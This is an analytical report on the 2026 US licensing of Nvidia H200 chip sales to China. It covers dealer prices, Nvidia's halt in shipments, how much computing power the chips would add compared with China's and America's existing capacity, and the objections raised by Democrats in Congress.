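By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, one person told Reuters. That is about $110,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. The price had roughly tripled in a year. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

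The earlier price supports the $27,000 estimate. It was a third of 6 million yuan, or about $37,000 per chip including the chip's share of the server. That leaves about $10,000 per chip for the other parts and the dealer's profit, which is plausible. The October price is a poor guide to Nvidia's revenue because the extra money goes to the dealers. It was also an asking price from a single source, and buyers may have paid less.

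Reuters attributed the high prices to limited authorized supply. Limited supply can't fully explain why prices tripled, because a year earlier there was no authorized supply. Demand must have grown by much more than the small legal deliveries could satisfy, which fits the reports that Chinese companies were struggling to find enough computing power for AI.

The prices also give dealers a strong reason to move chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. A dealer who bought a server in Hong Kong for 2 million yuan and sold it on the mainland for 6 million would make about $600,000 before expenses. US officials would find the resale hard to detect because it would happen after the chips had left the United States under a valid license.

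### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress told analysts on November 17 that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* noted that the company stopped despite having US approval for the sales. Neither Nvidia nor the US government appears to have said that Washington revoked the licenses.

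Her statement about shipments is stronger evidence of a halt than Nvidia's forecast, because Nvidia also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips there.

Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the announcement, and Kress, the chief financial officer, had taken over temporarily. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that, on the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a new board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first board chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This suggests that the board was paying more attention to the political risks of selling abroad,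 but Jones did not link his remark to the H200.

The US government had also issued new chip rules on November 16, the day before the call. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rules took effect on November 19 and require a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. They mainly target Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. H200s shipped to China itself already needed a license, so the new rules do not obviously require Nvidia to stop shipping licensed ones.

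The timing alone does not show that Huang's departure or the new rules caused the halt. Kress's statement does not date the last shipment, and if Nvidia sent it in October, neither event could have caused the halt unless the company knew about it in advance. Shipments may have stopped simply because Nvidia and its customers had little reason to send more. Beijing was still refusing large imports, and Hong Kong could not power the chips it already had.

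The halt does not end all of Nvidia's business in China. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules. The cards had a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. These orders may not all lead to deliveries, however. Chinese companies had also reportedly ordered more than two million H200s in December 2025.

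More H200s could enter the mainland even if Nvidia never resumes shipping. Chips that Chinese companies already own in Hong Kong need only Beijing's permission to cross the border. If Nvidia still owns most of the chips there, it would first have to complete the sales. Kress did not say whether the halt covers chips that have already left the United States.

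## How much computing power would the licensed chips add in China?

The 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 would raise the AI computing power inside China by about a third if they all arrived. The AMD chips approved alongside them would bring the increase to more than half. But Nvidia seems to have sold only about 89,000 H200s to China by late October, enough for an increase of about 5%. Chinese companies probably rent more computing power abroad than all the approved H200s would provide.

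These estimates are in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed and differ mainly in memory.

### How the H200 compares with other chips

The table below compares the H200 with the H20, the B300 (Nvidia's top Blackwell chip) and the Ascend chips that Huawei is making in 2026. It combines Nvidia's specifications with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress.

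| Chip | 8-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | One-way link speed (gigabytes per second) | Chips in the fastest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 450 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 450 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 900 | 72 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 1,500 (whole numbers only) | 128 | 3.2 | 400 | 384 |
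| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 8,192 |

Nvidia advertises 900 gigabytes per second for the H200's link, but that counts traffic in both directions, so the table gives half.

The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic and about twice as fast as Huawei's 950 chips, but less than half as fast as the B300. The 950 is slower than Huawei's own 910C from 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's processor smaller because smaller processors are less likely to contain a manufacturing defect.

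Huawei does best in networking. Its 8,192-chip system, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects far more chips than Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, while data for a distant chip in Huawei's system passes through shared connections that can become congested. The 1,000 gigabytes per second in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Huawei has not published figures showing how fast the data gets across.

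Software widens Nvidia's lead. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei could soon have a chip that matches the H200. In September 2026 it moved up the release of the Ascend 960DT, its next training chip, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026). Huawei says the 960 chips are about twice as fast as their predecessors, which would put the 960DT at about 2,000 teraFLOPS. But the company admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

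### Which measure matters for training and for running models

Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, as long as the links between chips are fast enough to keep them busy. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

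The H20 has only 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for decode. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where its slow memory matters less.

H100-equivalents measure only a chip's arithmetic speed, so they are a better guide to computing power for training than for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

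Price matters too, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that, per dollar, the H200 provides about 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B300 and about the same memory bandwidth. It calculated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more on H200s.

Nvidia's marketing makes the gap look much larger. The company has advertised 30 times better inference performance for Blackwell than for the H200. The Institute for Progress divided that figure by three factors:

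30 ÷ 2 ÷ 3.5 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.7

The first factor removes the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell supports and the H200 does not. Few developers were making full use of it in late 2025. The second assumes that the buyer can link H200s in groups of more than eight, and the third adjusts for the H200's lower price.

The second adjustment is the most doubtful, because Nvidia no longer seems to sell the equipment for larger groups. Industry experts told the institute that without this adjustment, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective for a typical large "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment. That range is probably a better guide for a company serving a large model to many users.

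### What 750,000 H200s could do

Ten buyers at the reported US limit could have bought 750,000 H200s, more than BIS had approved by May 11. With 8-bit numbers, the chips' combined peak speed would be:

750,000 × 1,979 trillion = about 1.48 × 10²¹ operations per second

The licensed chips would add 1,484 exaFLOPS of computing power. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The chips alone would draw up to 525 megawatts. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the servers would need about 956 megawatts. If cooling and electrical losses added a fifth, the total would be about 1,150 megawatts.

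The time needed to train a model depends on three more assumptions:

- **Size of the run:** 10²⁷ operations. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI*, considered this reasonable for leading models of early 2026.
- **Share of peak speed used:** 40%, the rate assumed in the same discussion. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.
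- **Precision:** 8-bit numbers throughout.

At 40% of peak speed, 750,000 H200s would do about 5.9 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second and finish the run in about 19 days. The table gives the same calculation for other quantities.

| Number of H200s | What the number represents | Peak speed (exaFLOPS) | Server power (megawatts) | Time for one large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to each of several companies | 20 | 13 | 4 years |
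| 75,000 | US limit per buyer in May | 148 | 96 | 195 days |
| 200,000 | Upper limit on the imports Beijing was reportedly considering in July | 396 | 255 | 73 days |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 1,187 | 765 | 24 days |
| 750,000 | Ten buyers at the US limit | 1,484 | 956 | 19 days |

The times for the larger quantities are unrealistically short because no company would own all the chips, and splitting a run among hundreds of thousands of chips at different sites would leave more of them idle. At 30% of peak speed, 750,000 chips would take 26 days to finish the run, or 52 days if the developer also used 16-bit numbers.

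The assumed run may also be too small for late 2026. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run, and estimates that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. A run of that size would take two and a half times as long as the table shows.

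The rows for 10,000 and 75,000 chips describe what one company could do. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. A company with 75,000 H200s could finish the assumed run within that limit. With 10,000, it could do only about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in nine months, less than two-fifths of Grok 4's total, so it would need other chips as well to train a model of that size.

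A Chinese developer that used all its H200s for a final training run would have none left for experiments or for serving customers. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

### How much computing power China already has

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate mostly covers chips obtained by the end of 2025 and excludes the H200 orders then pending.

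| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates for each chip |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centers |

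The first three sources, all inside China, total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The 579,868 approved H200s would add 32% to that amount, 200,000 would add 11%, and the 30,000 to 60,000 that had probably reached the mainland by early November would add 2% to 3%.

AMD's MI325X probably falls in the upper tariff band, which would make it at least 1.3 times as fast as the H200. The 300,000 approved MI325Xs would then provide about 394,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the computing power that BIS had approved, although they made up 34% of the chips.

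ChinaTalk published a second estimate, also about 2.8 million, based on how much computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. Its author, Nick Corvino, said this method involved more guesswork than counting chips and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Epoch AI's figures give a similar total for chips inside China. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so their share was about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.7 million. This is only a partial check, because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for many of its figures.

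#### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably given China far more computing power than the H200 licenses have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of the central estimate is based on indictments and news investigations, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The central estimate is about seven times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales through October 2026.

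Trade records support the idea that smuggling was extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the records do not show what was in the servers.

A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's simulation first gave 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The result rose to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

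#### Rented capacity

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, including Blackwell chips they cannot legally import. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents relies heavily on data centers in Southeast Asia, especially one in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance.

Other estimates vary much more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts with the roughly 16 million that major American cloud providers own and allows for what US AI developers rent. The high figure is best read as a ceiling because it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's computing power. Cloud providers do not publish the true number, if they track it.

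ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. These delays seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle at a large site, because chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data center during training, and engineers in China would only need to send instructions and training data. Rules on moving Chinese users' data abroad could be a bigger problem. The US licensing rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, may also reduce the supply of chips to rent.

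### Huawei's output and its limits

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. The approved H200s would provide about two-thirds as much arithmetic as that year's production. They would also provide about 72% as much memory bandwidth, calculated by multiplying Epoch AI's chip counts by each chip's bandwidth.

Epoch AI's estimate starts with memory, because Huawei does not have enough high-bandwidth memory for all its chips. About 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in large quantities. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, built with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Only about 240,000, all 950DTs, use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and smuggled memory from 2026 could supply 80,000 more. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but its total matches a Wall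 Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. After that it will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT. Epoch AI expects CXMT's production to grow quickly, but estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output.

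Chip manufacturing is a smaller constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 for manufacturing to stop being the bottleneck. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank silicon wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer.

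US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced manufacturing machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can with the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated in late 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI has more recently forecast a ratio of 17.5 for 2027.

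Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most. *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* (Yang, 2025) reports that Chris McGuire had also estimated 4%. He assumed that Huawei would make two million chips, which he considered very aggressive. Using Epoch AI's figures, two million chips would put Huawei at about 5%, so the two estimates match only because their other assumptions also differ.

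### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a republished Reuters story. The card is for powerful desktop computers, but the buyers plan to use it mainly for inference. It has 84 gigabytes of memory, according to HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026).

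The RTX Pro 5500 complies with US export rules, which limits how much computing power it could add. A chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needs a license. If the card is below that threshold, its 8-bit speed is below 600 teraFLOPS, about 30% of the H200's. Three million cards would then provide at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as Huawei's output for 2026.

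Nvidia cannot make nearly enough of these cards to fill the orders. One source told Reuters that customers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, and another said Nvidia could make no more than three million cards for the whole world in 2027. At that rate, the three companies would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, with the computing power of at most 45,000 to 91,000 H100s.

None of this computing power was available in 2026. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026), a Korean article on the same orders, reported that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. Chinese companies expected to have only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, or about 1% of their orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

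The orders are still good evidence of unmet demand. The RTX card offers at least 28% less arithmetic per dollar than an H200 at its reported price of $27,000. In 2025, Chinese buyers avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it cost too much for its performance.

### How the licensed chips compare with US computing power

OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is nearly three times what all the approved H200s would provide, and almost as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China. The OpenAI figure is a year old, and the company's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

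Much of OpenAI's capacity belongs to cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so their share was about 14 million. The approved H200s would equal about 4% of that share.

Nvidia's production is also growing quickly. Epoch AI expects the company's 2026 output to equal the computing power of 23 million H100s, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, Nvidia would need a little over nine days to produce as much computing power as all the approved H200s.

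The largest sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

### The Institute for Progress projection

The day before Trump announced the H200 policy, the Institute for Progress projected that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. The projection covered only chips produced that year and assumed no US chip exports to China and no smuggling.

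The range depends on how American developers use Blackwell chips. The lower figure is based on the chips' 8-bit speed, and the higher one on developers making full use of 4-bit arithmetic. 4-bit arithmetic triples the B300's speed but does not speed up the H200 or Huawei's chips, which the institute assumed could not use it.

The institute expected unlimited H200 exports to reduce the US advantage to between 1.3 and 4 times using 8-bit speeds, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. It assumed some smuggling of Blackwell chips and up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies. It also considered whether making H200s for China would leave less factory capacity for American orders.

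Neither scenario happened. Washington allowed limited sales, and Beijing blocked most of them. The institute had noted that China had no restrictions on the H200 and had expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers. Within about a month, Chinese officials began telling companies to pause their orders. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the institute had expected China to buy more than two million chips in a year if there were no restrictions, over 20 times Nvidia's estimated sales through October.

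The institute also seems to have underestimated Chinese production, which it expected to be 1% to 2% of US output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output alone at nearly 4% of Nvidia's, partly because Huawei could still use its foreign memory and found a way to make the 950PR without high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which would put China's total output for 2026 at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The table adds different numbers of H200s to that total and compares each result with Nvidia's 23 million.

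| H200s added to Chinese production | Nvidia's output compared with China's new supply |
|---|---|
| None | 21 times |
| 89,000, estimated sales through October | 19 times |
| 579,868, approved by May 11 | 14 times |
| 2 million, expected without restrictions | 7 times |

The first row matches the bottom of the institute's range partly by coincidence, because Nvidia also sells chips to many other countries and American companies also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. The table also leaves out smuggled and rented chips. If Chinese companies rented another 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, for example, the ratio with estimated H200 sales would fall from 19 to about 14, the same as if all the approved H200s had arrived.

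## Why did Democrats in Congress oppose the licenses, and what could they do?

Democrats in Congress argued that the H200 would help China's military, that some buyers had military ties, and that the licenses went against the purpose of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). They also objected to the secrecy around the approvals and accused Trump of favoring Nvidia. Several senior Republicans shared some of these concerns.

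Democrats were the minority party in both chambers, so they could demand the licensing records, but they could not publish them or pass a ban by themselves. By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put new chip limits in the annual defense bill. Those limits would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China but still allow sales of the H200.

### The criticism in May 2026

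Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because he thought Lutnick's April testimony conflicted with what Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said in March. He asked how many H200s the department had licensed for China, how many more it planned to license, and how many had shipped "as of today". He wanted an answer within a week. His office released the letter on May 5, but he probably wrote it on April 30, the date his press release gives for "as of today".

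Lutnick does not appear to have replied in public. The licensing records that came out in November answer two of the three questions. By May 11, BIS had approved 579,868 H200s and Nvidia had shipped none of them, which supports Lutnick's testimony about deliveries. The records do not show how many more chips the department planned to license, so Congress still could not tell whether the final total would be close to 580,000 or much higher.

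On May 14, the day Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the chips, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer wrote on X that giving China access to the technology was "dangerous" and threatened the US lead in AI, according to Benzinga's *Chuck Schumer Says Trump's Plan To Sell AI Chips To Military-Linked Chinese* (2026). He also said that some of the buyers had alleged ties to China's military.

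Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Trump of "handing Xi Jinping some of our most advanced AI chips". In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale of Advanced AI*, she said "we all knew what was coming" and connected the clearances to Huang's last-minute invitation to join Trump's flight to Beijing.

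The dates do not support that connection. Trump called Huang on May 12, and BIS had approved all the chips in its summary by May 11. Trump also had not handed Xi any chips by then, because Beijing was stopping Chinese companies from completing their purchases. But Warren's broader complaint about Huang's access to the president does not depend on the flight, since Huang had lobbied Trump for months before the December decision.

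House Democrats said less about the H200 that month. Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, issued a statement on May 15 about Trump's China visit. None of the May headlines in the committee Democrats' press release archive mentions the chips. Meeks had already stated his position in a bill and a demand for records in December, and in a warning in March.

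### Military use

Trump's Justice Department supplied some of the Democrats' evidence that the H200 had military uses. On December 8, 2025, hours before Trump said he would allow the sales, the department announced that it had shut down a network smuggling the same chips to China. The department described the chips as "integral to modern military applications".

Four days later, seven Democratic senators, including Warren and Schumer, quoted those words in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They asked whether he agreed with the Justice Department, and whether he agreed that developers use the H200 for AI with military applications, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

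It was awkward for the administration to call a chip a security threat in the morning and approve its sale later the same day, even though prosecutors have a reason to emphasize the danger of goods they accuse people of smuggling. The two positions can be consistent if licensing makes the difference, because a license lets officials choose the buyer and set conditions, which they can't do when chips are smuggled.

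Two senior military officers had also publicly warned about selling advanced AI chips to China, according to *President Trump’s Trip to China*, a late-May Senate Banking Committee report by Warren's staff. They were Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, and General Joshua Rudd, the director of the National Security Agency. Rudd gave his warning in February, in written answers to Warren while the Senate was considering his nomination. Senator Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had made a similar argument in December, according to his office's *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*.

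An Nvidia spokesperson responded that offering the H200 to "approved commercial customers, vetted by the Department of Commerce" struck a "thoughtful balance", according to Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'*. The administration pointed to its licensing conditions, including the ban on military use and the requirement that buyers screen their own customers.

Coons did not think that vetting could solve the problem. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party and the military have so much control over private companies that selling the chips to any company in China was a serious risk. If he is right, a commercial buyer's promises offer little protection, because the government could order the company to share its computing power, and the only consistent policy would be a ban. The administration's position depends on officials being able to identify buyers who will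 keep the military from using their chips, and to find out if they don't.

Neither side offered evidence of a licensed H200 in military use, and there could not have been any in May because no licensed chips had shipped. The dispute was about how much risk to accept in advance. Chinese data centers are hard to inspect, which supports Coons's position, because US officials might never learn that a buyer had broken its promise.

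### Buyers with alleged military ties

Schumer and Warren's staff both raised a narrower objection, that the administration had chosen the wrong buyers. Someone who accepts sales to ordinary Chinese companies might still oppose sales to companies that the Defense Department links to the military. Four of the approved buyers were on the department's list of such companies by November.

The Defense Department added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, but officials seem to have known about the alleged military ties earlier. Warren's staff cited a February 14 *Financial Times* article headlined "US concludes Alibaba and BYD have links to Chinese military". The government granted the first H200 license that month. BIS therefore probably had access to the finding before it approved most of the chips, even though the Defense Department had not yet formally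 listed the two companies.

The Commerce Department defended the licenses in general by saying that applicants had to meet additional security requirements. That does not address this objection, because the January rule does not disqualify companies on the Pentagon list. The approvals could be legal and still be unwise. To justify them, officials would need to explain why they trusted a buyer that another department considered a military company, and they do not appear to have done so publicly.

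### The purpose of the export control law

In a letter of December 22, 2025, to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, Meeks and Warren argued that approving H200 licenses would be "deeply at odds" with ECRA. They cited the law's policy of restricting exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", along with the Justice Department's description of the chips, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025).

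They also saw the H200 decision as part of a pattern. In November 2025, Kessler had let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy tens of thousands of advanced AI chips, worth an estimated $1 billion. Meeks and Warren objected to those approvals because of the two countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

ECRA also requires the government to consider the effect of export controls on the US economy before using them, and to use them only as far as necessary. The military contribution must be one that would harm US national security. The administration could therefore argue that a limited number of older chips, sold under conditions, would not contribute enough militarily to justify a ban, and that the sales would benefit the US economy.

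ECRA leaves that judgment mostly to the executive branch. The sentence Meeks and Warren quoted is a statement of policy that does not name particular chips or countries. ECRA also exempts licensing decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. The letter made a reasonable argument about what Congress had intended in 2018, but it gave Democrats little power to stop a license, and they needed a more specific law to do that.

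### Favoritism toward Nvidia

Democrats said Trump had changed a national security policy to help a company with unusual access to him. In their December letter, the seven senators described a "charm offensive" by Nvidia that reportedly included a private meeting with Trump, a donation to his White House ballroom and personal lobbying by Huang. They asked Lutnick for a list of his meetings with Huang. Schumer told the Senate that Trump was "selling out America for his own ego and his own gain", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*.

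House Democrats focused on the payment to the government. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, Brad Sherman of California asked in January, "Do we sell F-35s to China if we get a 15% cut?" and Meeks said that national security "should not be for sale". Sherman's 15% figure came from the earlier H20 plan, and the H200 charge was 25%. His question is still fair, because the payment does not reduce the military risk of a sale.

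In their May report, Warren's staff also raised Trump's personal financial interest in Nvidia. They cited his financial disclosures, which listed a purchase of $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia stock, apparently in the first quarter of 2026. Trump had announced the H200 policy in December 2025, so a purchase in 2026 could not have been the original reason for it. But he would have owned the stock while BIS was deciding on licenses that could affect its price.

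The staff also wrote that the clearances could be worth up to $26 billion. Reaching that total would take sales of about 750,000 chips, the most that ten buyers could purchase under the reported US limit, at roughly $35,000 each. The price reported in December was much lower, at $27,000. At that price, the 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved would bring in about $15.7 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October were $2.4 billion.

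Nvidia and Trump both defended the policy as good for American jobs and manufacturing. Some of the administration's decisions are also hard to explain as simple favoritism. BIS approved 300,000 chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor, and only about a sixth of the H200s that Nvidia had asked to sell to Tencent. The administration also imposed customer-screening terms that Nvidia had resisted. Huang had access that few executives have and got much of the policy he had lobbied for, but the public evidence does not show that the donations or the stock caused the decision.

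Democrats were not the only critics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Trump "keeps getting convinced to put Nvidia's interest ahead of America's". In March, the Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana joined Warren in complaining that BIS was relying too much on what Nvidia told it.

On March 23, Banks and Warren wrote to Lutnick and asked him to immediately pause and review all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips and servers bound for China and Southeast Asia. They cited the recent indictment over an alleged plot to smuggle chips in Super Micro servers. They wrote that BIS "can no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives" who stand to profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

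The indictment concerned smuggling, but the senators' point also applies to licensed sales, because under the January rule Nvidia itself vouches for the customers whose orders it wants. The licenses were still valid on May 11, so Lutnick evidently did not agree to a lasting pause.

### Chips for Chinese companies' overseas units

A separate dispute began on May 31, when the Commerce Department unexpectedly issued guidance on sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies outside China. BIS had required a license since 2023 for sales to companies with a Chinese parent. In *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump for allowing AI chips*, Alper (2026) reported for Reuters that the guidance closed a possible loophole that may have led American companies to export even Blackwell chips to such subsidiaries.

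Warren and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey criticized the administration the next day. Warren said its failure to update the export rules over the previous year and a half "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American chips to reach companies headquartered in China, and she called for Lutnick to testify. The Commerce Department did not immediately comment, but its guidance suggests that officials also saw a problem.

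If such sales took place, they may have mattered more than the H200 licenses. Nvidia's top Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as the H200, and a company that believed it needed no license would not have gone through the buyer checks or followed the volume limits. But neither senator said how many chips were involved, and Warren's wording shows that she was not certain any had gone to the subsidiaries.

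The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies own, but it left them able to rent chips in someone else's data center. The Commerce Department addressed that in November with a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five additional countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

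### Secrecy and the power to demand records

ECRA lets Congress see individual license applications. The chair or the top minority-party member of a committee that oversees export controls can request any information the Commerce Department has obtained in running those controls, including applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence, and the department must provide it. This is unusual because the minority party normally cannot force an agency to hand over documents.

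Meeks and Warren used this power in their letter of December 22. They asked for the H200 records by January 12, 2026, and a briefing before BIS approved any license. Nvidia had applied three days earlier to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, so the department already had at least one application to send them.

The information arrived almost two months late. Nvidia had announced the first license on February 25, but Meeks and Warren did not comment on its contents until March 16. After reading about it, they said they were "more concerned than ever" in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Warren Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*. They called for a bipartisan law to stop China from obtaining the technology.

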